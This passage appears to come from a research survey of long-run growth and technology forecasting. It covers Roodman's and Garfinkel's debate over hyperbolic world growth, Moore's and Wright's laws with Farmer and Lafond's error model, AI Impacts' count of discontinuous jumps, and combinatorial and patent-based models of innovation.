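Roodman's preferred series contains 36 figures for GWP, 21 of them for dates before 1500. Each figure is an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of output per person. Of those 21, only the figures for the years 1 and 1000 use income estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. For 10,000 BC, Roodman assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year. He interpolated income for the other 18, assuming that it rose in step with population.

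The early population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which gives 7, 14, 27 and 50 million people for 4000, 3000, 2000 and 1000 BC. These are so close to one doubling per millennium that they look like the product of a rule of thumb. McEvedy and Jones write of their methods, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other published estimates rarely differ from one another by more than 30 per cent, but they were copied and adjusted from earlier figures, so their agreement does little to confirm them. HYDE, a historical database for climate modelling, gives a margin of error of 75 per cent either way for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC.

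Interpolation can make a jerky history look smooth. Suppose output doubled between 3000 and 2900 BC and then stagnated for nine centuries. A series with figures only for 3000 and 2000 BC would show steady growth of 0.07 per cent a year. If a researcher filled in the missing centuries by interpolation, the series would gain nine points exactly on that trend, and a statistical fit would treat them as nine more pieces of evidence for smooth growth. Roodman declined to use HYDE's interpolated population figures for this reason.

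Roodman's interpolation is wrong in at least one place. Average income in Europe probably rose after the Black Death, because fewer people shared the same land. But he tied income to population, so in his series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

The economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson adapted, filled the gaps differently. He measured how income and population growth moved together between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, and applied that relation to all earlier times. In his estimates, income per person rises strongly between the years 1 and 1000 and only slightly between 1000 and 1500, whereas in Maddison's later estimates it falls slightly in the first period and rises a lot in the second. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's data rise roughly in line with the size of the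 economy. Part of this pattern comes from his method, because he assigned higher incomes when population grew faster.

Roodman's result hardly changes when De Long's figures replace his own. With both series ending in 2000, B falls from 0.60 to 0.52. Raising or lowering all the figures by their estimated margins of error, which are largest for the oldest figures, gives values of B between 0.49 and 0.62. These checks account for errors in the level of output, but not for the possibility that the real path between the estimates was much less smooth.

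### Garfinkel's objection and Roodman's reply

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed these sources and found very little support for hyperbolic growth before modern times. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined archaeological data that he believes economists had not analysed, including population estimates from radiocarbon dating. The best-grounded datasets conflicted at least weakly with a hyperbola. He concludes that a one-off rise in growth around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as hyperbolic growth does.

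A hyperbola may fit ten thousand years of data mainly because it has to pass through that one rise. To see how much the earlier data contribute, Garfinkel fitted the growth equation only to population figures up to 1700. The exponent B was between about −0.2 and 0.5, which is consistent with either no acceleration or a moderate one.

The result is also very sensitive to individual estimates. The atlas puts the population in the year 1 at 168 million, while Johansen and Sornette used 300 million. With the atlas's figure, population grew by 0.037 per cent a year over the previous ten millennia and by 0.064 per cent a year over the next fifteen centuries. With 250 million, the rates would be 0.041 and 0.037 per cent, and the acceleration would disappear.

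Garfinkel also has doubts about the mechanism. Kremer's model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data, depending on the estimation method. Garfinkel also thinks the history of agriculture suggests that Kremer gives innovation too large a role, since clearing new land and spreading existing crops and animals can raise output for centuries without new ideas.

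Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. Garfinkel defines hyperbolic growth as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. But output becomes infinite at a finite date for any B above zero, and Roodman's estimate is only 0.55. Rejecting a B of 1 refutes Kremer's simplest model, but not the claim that growth has accelerated.

Roodman is right about the mathematics, but Garfinkel's range for B before 1700 includes zero, even though it excludes 1. The evidence that B is above zero comes largely from later centuries. Roodman also gives the oldest figures only about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are so uncertain. His formal test decisively rejects constant exponential growth, but there that means a single growth rate since 10,000 BC, which neither Hanson nor Garfinkel proposes.

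Roodman also objected, more generally, that Garfinkel never specified how far the data could stray from each curve. Without such a rule, any curve fits, because the error term can account for any gap between the curve and the data. But Roodman accepted that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and said he puts significant weight on the possibility that all of those episodes are in the past.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended continuous acceleration in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay. He agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable, but argued that discarding them leaves open whether growth was smooth or came in jumps. Three separate exponentials have more adjustable numbers than Roodman's equation, so they ought to fit better. The jumps in the radiocarbon data come at different dates in different regions. Christiano had also fitted curves to simulated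 histories with continuous underlying growth. Two unrelated curves spliced together often fit these histories well, so an apparent break in a noisy series is weak evidence of a real one.

### Nielsen's claim that nothing took off

Ron Nielsen's *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene* goes much further than Roodman. It argues from Maddison's data that growth was hyperbolic all along, and that historians have mistaken the shape of the curve for a takeoff at the industrial revolution.

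Roodman's figures make smooth acceleration look plausible. When the inverse of output is plotted against time, as Yakovenko did for population, a straight line through the values for 1000 and 1870 comes within 11 per cent of output in 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, with no kink around the time of the first factories. The line is still within 7 per cent of output in 1950, but it reaches zero, which means infinite output, in about 1974.

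The curve fits the growth rates less well than the totals. It implies that output grew by 0.31 per cent a year in the seventeenth century and 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1820. The actual rates were 0.13 and 0.52 per cent, so the growth rate quadrupled, whereas the curve implies it rose by about half. Nielsen is right that a hockey-stick graph does not prove a takeoff, but fitting a curve to the totals does not rule one out, especially when the curve's constants come from the same few figures.

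### English productivity since 1250

England has far better records than the world as a whole. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses these records to estimate productivity, the output people get from given amounts of land, labour and capital. It works from real wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the period, instead of guessing at total output.

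Their simplest version assumes that land is fixed, so that more workers mean lower wages:

w = φ + a − α·l.

Here w is the logarithm of real wages, l the logarithm of the number of workers and a the logarithm of productivity. The constant α sets how strongly extra workers depress wages, and φ is another constant. The Black Death can be used to measure α because plague cut the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Between 1300 and 1450 the population halved and wages rose substantially. Once α is known, any change in wages that the number of workers does not explain must be a change in productivity.

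By 1630 both population and wages had returned almost exactly to their levels of 1300, which implies that productivity had not grown in between. Then wages and population began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate zero productivity growth before 1600, 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The rates have changed between versions of the study, but the starting date has stayed at 1600. An early abstract, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1810, and Bouscasse and colleagues (2023) gave 3 per cent from 1600 to 1760.

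The two jumps in these results, after three and a half centuries of no growth, could be a product of the method. In slides for a talk, Bouscasse and colleagues (2022) explain that they let average productivity growth change at only two dates, one fixed at 1760 and one estimated from the data. Such a model would show a gradual acceleration as separate jumps. The estimate of zero growth also has a margin of error, which includes the very slow growth that Kremer's population figures imply for 1200 to 1500. The English data are therefore consistent with either a standstill or the early part of a hyperbola.

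The estimated size of the second step depends on whether the calculation allows for steam power making production less dependent on land. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth of the industrial revolution to that change, and without allowing for it they find a much larger break in productivity in 1810. Specialists also disagree about the whole period. Gregory Clark's series has English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 95 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Small bends in the curve for the ancient world therefore mean very little, since experts can differ this much about one well-documented country.

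The study also casts doubt on population as a measure of technology. In pre-industrial England, population caught up with technology more slowly than Kremer's model assumes, taking more than a century to recover even half of a loss from plague. A sudden improvement in technology would therefore appear in the population figures as a gradual rise lasting centuries. Most early figures for world output are really population figures, so they would look smooth even if technology had advanced in jumps.

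### Whether another jump would follow

Even if past growth came in separate jumps, it could accelerate again. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, makes this point in his blog post *A note on historical economic growth*, asking whether a still faster growth mode could follow industry if industry was itself a new mode. Hanson's pattern can even lead to a singularity. If each mode were a hundred times faster than the last and enlarged the economy by the same factor, each would last about a hundredth as long, so infinitely many would fit into a finite time.

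Garfinkel's account of a one-off transition gives no reason to expect another. So for a forecaster, the shape of the past curve matters less than whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions had a common cause that is still at work. Two cases are too few to settle that question statistically.

An accelerating economy does not have to keep rising, either. Roodman simulated an economy in which technology, capital, population and skills all feed one another, and added a stock of natural resources that production uses up. Output took off as before, but depleted the resources so quickly that it then fell to zero. He hopes this outcome is unrealistic, since the simulated people never change their behaviour as the resources run out.

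## Forecasting single technologies: Moore's law, Wright's law and sudden jumps

Single technologies are much better documented than the ancient world economy. Dozens of products, from transistors to beer, have yearly records of prices and output. Researchers can therefore run thousands of hindcasts, which use earlier data to predict later values that are already known, and measure a forecasting rule's typical error. Nobody can do this with world output, because it has only one history.

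### Two rules for falling costs

Most forecasts for one technology use one of two rules. Moore's law originally described the number of components on a chip, but forecasters now use the name for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year:

c = c₀·e^(−μt).

Here c is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time and μ is the yearly rate at which the cost falls. The rule depends only on the date, so it predicts the same cost for 2030 whether factories double their output or close.

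Wright's law, or the experience curve, makes cost depend on cumulative production x, the number of units ever made:

c = a·x^(−w).

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.33, the cost falls by about 20 per cent. Many early studies found a fall close to 20 per cent, but Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, attributed this to a biased sample. In their set of 51 products, costs fell by about 5 per cent for wind turbines, 23 per cent for solar panels and 45 per cent for transistors with each doubling of cumulative production.

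Theodore Wright proposed his law in 1936 after studying aircraft production. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, he considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, which came from workers getting faster with practice and having better tools. Forecasters now apply his law to whole industries over decades, where much of the improvement comes from new designs. The formula may still fit, but Wright's explanation for it does not necessarily apply.

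The two rules give identical forecasts when cumulative production grows exponentially. Suppose x = x₀·e^(gt). Then t = ln(x/x₀)/g, and substituting this into Moore's law gives

c = c₀·(x/x₀)^(−μ/g),

which is Wright's law with w = μ/g. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the price of solar panels fell at a continuous rate of 12.1 per cent a year while cumulative production grew at 31.8 per cent. The ratio is 0.38, and estimating w directly also gives 0.38.

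Cumulative production usually does grow this smoothly, even when yearly production is erratic, because one bad year barely changes the running total. For benzene, the standard deviation of the yearly growth rate was about 11 percentage points for production and about 1 point for cumulative production. Most records begin after production did, however, and Lafond and colleagues estimated the missing early output by assuming it had grown exponentially, which accounts for part of the smoothness.

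### A contest between six formulas

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Moore's law and Wright's law against four alternatives. The researchers gathered every series they could find that covered at least ten consecutive years, included both cost and production, and used the same unit throughout. The resulting dataset covered 62 technologies in chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other fields, with records of 10 to 39 years.

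In the table, q is one year's production, and a, b and d are constants fitted separately for each formula.

| Rule | Formula for log cost | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | a + b·t | Time |
| Wright | a + b·log x | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | a + b·log(x − q) | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | a + b·log q | Economies of scale |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | a + b·log q + d·log(x − q) | Scale and earlier production |
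| Nordhaus | a + b·t + d·log x | Time and cumulative production |

For each technology, Nagy and colleagues took a past year, fitted every formula to the earlier data alone and forecast the cost in each later year on record. They then moved the starting year forward and repeated this. They measured the error as the gap between the logarithms of the actual and forecast costs, so a forecast of twice the true cost counted as badly as a forecast of half. They analysed 37,745 of these errors.

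Nagy and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the square root of the error rises in a straight line with the length of the forecast, with adjustments for each technology. A simple average would have been misleading because errors grow with the length of the forecast, and forecasts from neighbouring years tend to share the same mistake. On average, the square root of the error started at 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the formula, and rose by about 0.025 a year. In terms of cost, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty.

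Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula was worse at short horizons, and the Sinclair formula was worse at long ones, probably because its extra constant let it fit noise in the data. Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well but produced such erratic forecasts that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the final comparison. The choice among the remaining formulas mattered little, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

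The test also favored Wright's law, because each hindcast used the production that actually followed, whereas a real forecaster would have to predict production too. The later production figures may even have contained some information about later costs, because people buy more of a product when its price falls. Moore's law came a close second, which is a good result given that its forecasts used only the date.

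### Treating the price as a random walk

A fitted trend line can give odd short-term forecasts because it doesn't start from the current price. Nagy and colleagues extrapolated the cost of solar electricity from data ending in 2009. Expensive materials had pushed the cost up for several years, so their forecast for 2010 dropped sharply, back towards the old trend.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead started from the latest price. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

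y(t) = y(t−1) − μ + shock.

In this model, each year's cost equals last year's cost, lowered by the usual improvement and moved up or down by a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks do not fade, so if a shortage raises the price by 20 per cent, every later forecast is also 20 per cent higher, unless the new data change the estimate of μ. Farmer and Lafond found this model more accurate on average than a trend line, especially at short horizons.

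The model also shows how forecast errors should grow. To forecast h years ahead, take the average yearly change over the last n years and continue it from today's price. In those h years, h new shocks will occur, each with variance K², and together they contribute h·K². The estimate of μ is also wrong, because it is an average of n noisy changes and so has a variance of K²/n. The forecast repeats that mistake h times, which multiplies its variance by h². The total is

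variance of the error = K²·(h + h²/n).

The two parts are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. With five yearly changes and a horizon of 20 years, the terms in brackets are 20 and 80, so four-fifths of the variance comes from not knowing the trend. With 40 yearly changes, they would be 20 and 10.

Most of the series are too short to test this formula on individually. Farmer and Lafond therefore pooled 6,391 hindcasts from 53 technologies, dividing each error by the technology's past volatility to put products as different as milk and memory chips on the same scale. Each hindcast used six years of prices to predict prices up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

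The reason seems to be that shocks tend to persist, with a bad year often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond let each yearly change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, and chose θ = 0.63 because it reproduced the observed errors. Estimates taken directly from the price series averaged only about 0.25, so the higher value may also be compensating for something else, such as occasional changes in the trend. They accept that using a single θ for all technologies is probably wrong.

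The hindcasts may also somewhat overstate how accurate real forecasts would have been. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. A forecaster partway through the record would not have known which ones to drop. Even for the remaining 53, forecasts more than about eleven years ahead tended to be too optimistic, though few technologies have records long enough to test this.

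### A forecast for solar panels

In 2013 a solar panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, down from about $1,910 in 1956 at 2013 prices. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in cost, which had an average fall of about 10 per cent a year and a K of 0.15. The median forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is therefore 0.82·e^(−0.10·17), or $0.15 per watt.

The simple formula gives an error variance of 0.15²·(17 + 17²/33) = 0.58, and so a standard deviation of 0.76 in the logarithm of the price. Allowing for persistent shocks raises this to 1.03. Two standard deviations either way then mean multiplying or dividing the median by nearly 8. The same calculation for other years gives these prices per watt, in 2013 dollars:

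| Year | Median | 68% band | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31–0.80 | $0.19–1.28 |
| 2026 | $0.22 | $0.09–0.53 | $0.04–1.25 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05–0.42 | $0.02–1.18 |

Under this model, panels have about a 5 per cent chance of costing as much in 2030 as they did in 2013. Without persistent shocks, the chance would be little more than 1 per cent.

Anyone can compare the current price, adjusted for inflation, with the 2026 row. A price outside the 95 per cent band would be strong evidence against the model, but a price inside it would support the model only weakly, because the top of the band is about thirty times the bottom. A more informative test would take many such forecasts and check whether about 95 per cent of the outcomes fall within their bands.

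The forecast covers only the panels. Solar electricity also requires installation, land and often storage, whose costs follow their own trends. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems, without storage, would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (expected range 3 to 12 cents) and 2 cents in 2030 (expected range 0.4 to 11 cents).

### Does producing more make things cheaper?

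The two laws give different forecasts when production departs from its past exponential trend. Suppose the yearly growth of cumulative solar production suddenly halved from its past rate of 31.8 per cent. After ten years, Moore's law would still predict a price of 30 per cent of the starting level, but Wright's law would predict 55 per cent. If growth doubled instead, Wright's law would predict 9 per cent. A government deciding whether to subsidise a young industry therefore needs to know which law is right.

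Lafond and colleagues extended the random walk to Wright's law by making each year's change in log cost proportional to that year's growth in log cumulative production. In hindcasts on their 51 products, this version was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, even though they again supplied it with the true future production. Their formula for the error is

K²·(h + F²/P),

where F is the total future growth of log cumulative production and P is the sum of the squares of its past yearly growth. If production keeps growing at its old constant rate, this reduces to Farmer and Lafond's formula. If the growth rate doubles, the second term becomes four times as large. Wright's law is thus least certain about a large change in production, which is where it would be most useful.

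Ordinary price records cannot show whether rising production causes costs to fall. Falling costs can also raise production, because cheaper products sell better. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own output, such as inventions in other industries. Researchers usually try to account for this by adding a time trend to the regression, but cumulative production rises so steadily over time that the regression cannot separate its effect from the trend.

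Data from the Second World War offer a way around this. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines American military production, for which battlefield needs mostly determined demand. Output also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so it did not move in step with time. The data include 152 monthly series on labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, overall cost changes for more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten classes of contract.

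One of these series covers an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Monthly output peaked at 400 that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling, roughly in a straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales. If the savings had come only from high monthly output, they should have shrunk when output fell.

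Across all three datasets, growing experience and the passage of time each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. The later journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), finds roughly similar proportions. If that split applied to solar panels, doubling the growth rate of production would raise the yearly price fall from 12 to about 18 per cent, whereas Wright's law alone would give 24.

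The half-and-half split may be far off for a particular product, because the effect of experience varied widely. An earlier study of the Boeing plant that built B-17 bombers found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed. Another, of Liberty cargo ships, attributed most of the productivity gains to more machinery and equipment. The half associated with time may also include lessons that factories learned from one another's war work, so some of that improvement might not have occurred without the surge in production.

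Funk and Magee, cited by Lafond and colleagues, found that some technologies improved substantially before commercial production began. Wright's law cannot explain that progress, since cumulative production had hardly changed.

### How often trends jump

The random-walk model assumes that shocks are modest and frequent. The research group AI Impacts instead looked for cases where a single advance took a technology far beyond its previous trend, to help judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is.

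It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a measure has been improving by 1 per cent a year and an invention suddenly doubles it, the jump is worth 70 years. On a trend that improves by 40 per cent a year, the same doubling is worth two years. Slow-moving fields can therefore produce large jumps more easily than computing can.

The number of years of progress a jump represents also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. Suppose a measure rose from 1 to 2 over a century and then jumped to 4. The jump represents 200 years of progress at the earlier rate if growth was linear, but only 100 years if it was exponential.

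AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it is worth more. Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. These jumps came from 63 events, since one event can affect several measures. Many of the jumps were doubtful, because a noisy or patchy record can make ordinary progress look sudden. Only ten events produced a large jump that the researchers judged to be a clear departure from the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) adds five events with clear moderate jumps.

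The first nuclear weapons were a large jump, equal to about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Another was the discovery, starting in 1986, of materials that conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than before. But important inventions do not always produce a jump. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis, although penicillin cures the disease.

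These counts do not show how often a typical technology jumps, because the researchers chose trends that they thought might contain large jumps. According to Discover magazine, they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts (2015) describes the result as a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. The bound is high, since 15 of the 38 trends had at least one large jump before the researchers set aside the doubtful cases.

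Farmer and Lafond also saw changes of trend in their data, but found them too small and rare to make the forecasts unreliable. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results because the two projects collected different kinds of data. Farmer and Lafond used the ordinary cost of products already on sale, including many bulk chemicals, often over periods of less than twenty years. AI Impacts often looked at records, such as the fastest passenger crossing of the Atlantic, which a single new vehicle can break by a wide margin.

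Farmer and Lafond's error bands are therefore a poor guide to the risk of a jump. In their model of solar panels, an extra ten years' worth of progress in one year would be a shock of nearly seven standard deviations, with odds far below one in a billion. Those odds depend on the assumption that shocks are normally distributed. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of more extreme shocks, but a sample of established products is unlikely to include the inventions that replace them.

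### From one technology to technology as a whole

Technologies improve at very different rates, so a good forecast for one does not give the rate for another. In Farmer and Lafond's data, costs fell at continuous rates of about 2 per cent a year for milk, 50 per cent for transistors and 84 per cent for DNA sequencing. Nuclear electricity became more expensive, and coal costs about the same after inflation as it did in 1890. Neither Moore's law nor Wright's law explains these differences, though links between technologies may explain some of them.

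Combining technologies can also change the shape of the cost curve. If a product has two parts that cost the same at first, and the cost of one falls by 10 per cent a year while the other stays constant, the total cost initially falls by 5 per cent a year. After 30 years the improving part is almost free, and the total is falling by less than half a per cent a year, even though the cost of the improving part is still falling by 10 per cent a year. Coal power is similarly limited because fuel makes up about 40 per cent of its cost and has no downward trend. That cost would remain even if the power stations were free.

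The reverse happens when technologies can replace one another. If users keep switching to whichever option improves fastest, overall progress speeds up even though each option improves at a constant rate, much as in Hanson's sum of exponentials. Farmer and Lafond cite studies which found that computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. Technology as a whole can therefore slow down, improve at a constant rate or accelerate while single technologies follow steady trends.

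Progress can get harder even while a technology improves steadily. Moore's law continued for decades partly because the chip industry kept increasing its research effort, which a curve of cost against time doesn't show.

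## Models in which technologies build on one another

Inventors make new technologies mostly out of existing ones. *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies* gives the example of the car, which combines the bicycle, the horse carriage and the internal combustion engine. If most inventions come about this way, the trends of individual technologies belong to one process, because progress in each supplies parts for the others. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen describes such a process, in which every gain in efficiency leaves more time and energy for finding the next one. He extrapolates this feedback as a hyperbola with a singularity around 2040, though he concedes that his trends can be only partly quantified.

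### Counting combinations

A set of n components contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. Ten components form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, so a tenfold increase in components produces about a hundredfold increase in pairs. If inventors turned a fixed share of all pairs into inventions each year, the number of inventions N would grow according to dN/dt = μ·N². This is the hyperbolic equation Kremer derived for population, with a scale effect B of 1.

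The assumption of a fixed share is doubtful, because researchers have to work through the pairs. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) makes this point by comparing research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties. Suppose laboratories have 1,000 ideas and can examine 50,000 pairs a year, about a tenth of the total. With 10,000 ideas there are about 50 million pairs, and laboratories that have also grown tenfold can examine only 1 per cent of them. The supply of combinations then no longer matters much, and Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones. If that capacity grows exponentially, so does the number of inventions, and if it stays fixed, inventions arrive at a constant rate.

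### When combination leads to a singularity

*On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) starts from the general growth equation dN/dt = μ·N^(1+B), where B is 0 if each invention is a variation on a single older one and 1 if any two inventions can combine.

They then let an invention combine k earlier ones and let old inventions lose their usefulness. In one version, the chance that inventors reuse an invention is inversely proportional to the number of inventions made since, raised to the power a. Growth is then proportional to N^((1−a)·k), and a singularity occurs only if k is greater than 1/(1−a). If a is 0.5, combining two inventions at a time gives an exponent of 1 and exponential growth, while combining three gives an exponent of 1.5 and a singularity. Both a and k are hard to measure, so we cannot determine from the theory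 alone which kind of growth to expect.

In another version, inventions lose their usefulness exponentially as they age, so inventors draw mainly on a limited number of recent ones. Solé and colleagues give an example with 5,000 inventions at the start, in which inventors mostly use the latest half million. For about two centuries, growth stays close to a hyperbola that would become infinite in year 250. But as old inventions drop out of use, the usable stock stops growing, and the total eventually grows by a steady 200,000 inventions a year. A hyperbola fitted in year 200 would match the data closely but fail to predict this shift to steady growth.

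This slowdown depends on how the model defines age. Solé and colleagues measure an invention's age by the number of inventions that came after it, so faster invention makes everything obsolete sooner. If a fixed share δ of the usable stock U became obsolete each year instead, the stock would change by μ·U² − δ·U per year, and a stock above δ/μ would still reach infinity at a finite date. Obsolescence therefore prevents a singularity only if new inventions displace old ones quickly enough.

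### Three periods of US patents

Solé and colleagues compared their equation with US patents from 1835 to 2010. They plotted the yearly increase against the total and found three periods with different exponents.

| Period | Exponent, 1 + B | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | About 1 | Exponential |
| From then until the late twentieth century | About 0.5 | Slower than exponential |
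| From 1980 | About 2 | Hyperbolic |

Only the last period looks hyperbolic, and its exponent is uncertain because the text gives 2 while a caption gives 3/2. A separate fit to the recent data put the singularity in 2027 and B at about 1.14, which is above the maximum of 1 that the equation allows.

That date is now close enough to check the curve against actual patent numbers. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, count 9.83 million US patents granted up to 2017. If the total had followed the fitted curve from there, it would have reached about 28 million in 2024, but the US patent office issued patent number 12 million in June of that year.

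The journal version, *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016), leaves out the three-period fit and the 2027 date. It presents the model as a way to understand when singularities could occur and does not claim that the model reproduces the patent record. The mathematics still applies, but the paper no longer offers evidence that technology was following the hyperbola.

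### What patent counts leave out

Patent data include only inventions that the law allows to be patented and that inventors choose to patent. Companies keep some inventions secret, and scientists publish many others without patenting them. It is also unclear how patenting relates to falling costs, and Pichler and colleagues list this as a question for further research.

Changes in patent law can alter the growth in patents without any change in inventiveness. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically modified bacterium, opening a new field to patenting, and in 1982 Congress created a single court for patent appeals that proved more favorable to patent holders. The hyperbolic period begins at almost the same time. Solé and colleagues also started their fit in 1980 because of a drop in the series, which they attribute to new management policies at the patent office. A fit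 that starts near a low point will exaggerate the growth that follows.

Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies it involves. Hyejin Youn and colleagues, cited by Solé and colleagues, analyzed these codes and found that new capabilities were appearing more slowly even as inventors kept combining existing ones. The number of patents can therefore grow much faster than the stock of basic technologies, because inventors reuse those technologies.

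### One rule for population, output and patents

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, by Alessandro Bellina, Giordano De Marzo and Vittorio Loreto, tries to explain several growth curves with one rule. It uses the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", meaning everything that is one step away from what already exists. At each step, a system with M elements gains some fraction of the combinations it could form:

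M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ Aᵢ·(number of ways to choose i elements from M).

The fraction Aᵢ is normally smaller for larger combinations because they are harder to achieve. M elements have 2^M − 1 possible combinations of all sizes, which is 1,023 for ten elements and more than a billion for thirty. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto choose different terms of this rule for each series.

| Series | What combines | Growth | Fitted singularity |
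|---|---|---|---|
| World population | Pairs of people | Hyperbolic, B = 1 | 2084 |
| World output | Output and people | Hyperbolic, B = 0.5 | 2048 |
| US patents | Any number of technology codes | Exponential | None |

The rule is flexible enough to match almost any of these shapes once the shape is known. For output, the value of B comes from the observation that output has risen roughly with the square of population. This value is close to Roodman's 0.55, but the model did not predict it. For patents, each new code multiplies the number of patents by a constant factor under the rule. Patents therefore grow exponentially over time only because the number of codes increased linearly until 1980, a pattern the model takes from the data.

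The explanation for population is also weak. The model includes an N² term because it treats reproduction as an interaction between pairs. But doubling a population only doubles the number of couples, even though it quadruples the number of possible pairs. Kremer's feedback through ideas is a more plausible reason for B to be 1. The fitted equation also overestimates recent growth. It gives an increase of about 120 million a year for a population of 8 billion, while the actual average between 2020 and 2023 was about 75 million.

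Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto warn against taking the dates literally. They consider it almost impossible to estimate a singularity date reliably, because the result changes with the choice of the last observation. For one list of historical milestones, their margin of error is about 18 years either way. The margin for population is only 0.6 years, but this assumes that the hyperbola is correct. Von Foerster's date of 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years, rested on the same assumption and is nearly six decades earlier than theirs. As an example of a date that looked right by coincidence, they cite an earlier fit to output per person that put the singularity in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008.

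They add that the total becomes infinite only because the model treats time as continuous. If the same rule runs in yearly steps, the total may become enormous but is finite in every year. Their equations also include no resource limits, so they conclude that the singularity date is practically useless for predicting when growth will slow.

### Do linked technologies grow together?

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so researchers can follow actual links between technologies instead of counting possible ones. Pichler and colleagues sorted US patents into about 650 classes and calculated what share of each class's citations went to every other class. If technologies build on one another, a class should grow faster when the classes it cites are growing fast.

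They found this pattern for growth over one, five and ten years, and it became stronger over the decades. When they redirected each class's links to other classes at random, the correlation averaged about zero. One patent can belong to several classes and add to the growth of each, which could have produced some of the original correlation, so they repeated the analysis with an older system that puts each patent in a single main class. The pattern remained, though with more noise.

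To measure the size of the effect, they modelled the growth rate g of class i as

gᵢ = aᵢ + β·(average growth of the classes it cites),

where a is the contribution of growing research effort in the class itself. The average is weighted by citations and includes the class's citations to its own patents. If a is the same everywhere, every class grows at a/(1−β). With β at 0.85, links between patents therefore multiply the direct effect of research by nearly 7, and with β at 0.94 by nearly 17. At 1 or above, growth would feed on itself without limit.

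Pichler and colleagues estimated β at 0.85 for yearly growth, 0.93 for five-year growth and 0.94 for ten-year growth. For technology as a whole, β corresponds to 1 + B, so B is slightly below zero by these estimates, whereas the recent fit by Solé and colleagues put B above 1. Even 0.94 may be too high, because the equation has no term for events that affect all classes at once, such as a boom or a change in patent law, and these also make linked classes grow together.

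Pichler and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to data from 1947 to 2002 and predicting the number of patents in each class for every year from 2003 to 2017. Measured as a share of the actual number of patents, its errors were on average 20 percentage points smaller than those of standard forecasts based on each class's own past. The advantage rose to 28 points when they supplied the true future growth of the neighbouring classes, which a real forecaster would not have. Without that information, the model's forecasts were significantly better than the standard ones for 41 per cent of classes and significantly worse for 18 per cent.

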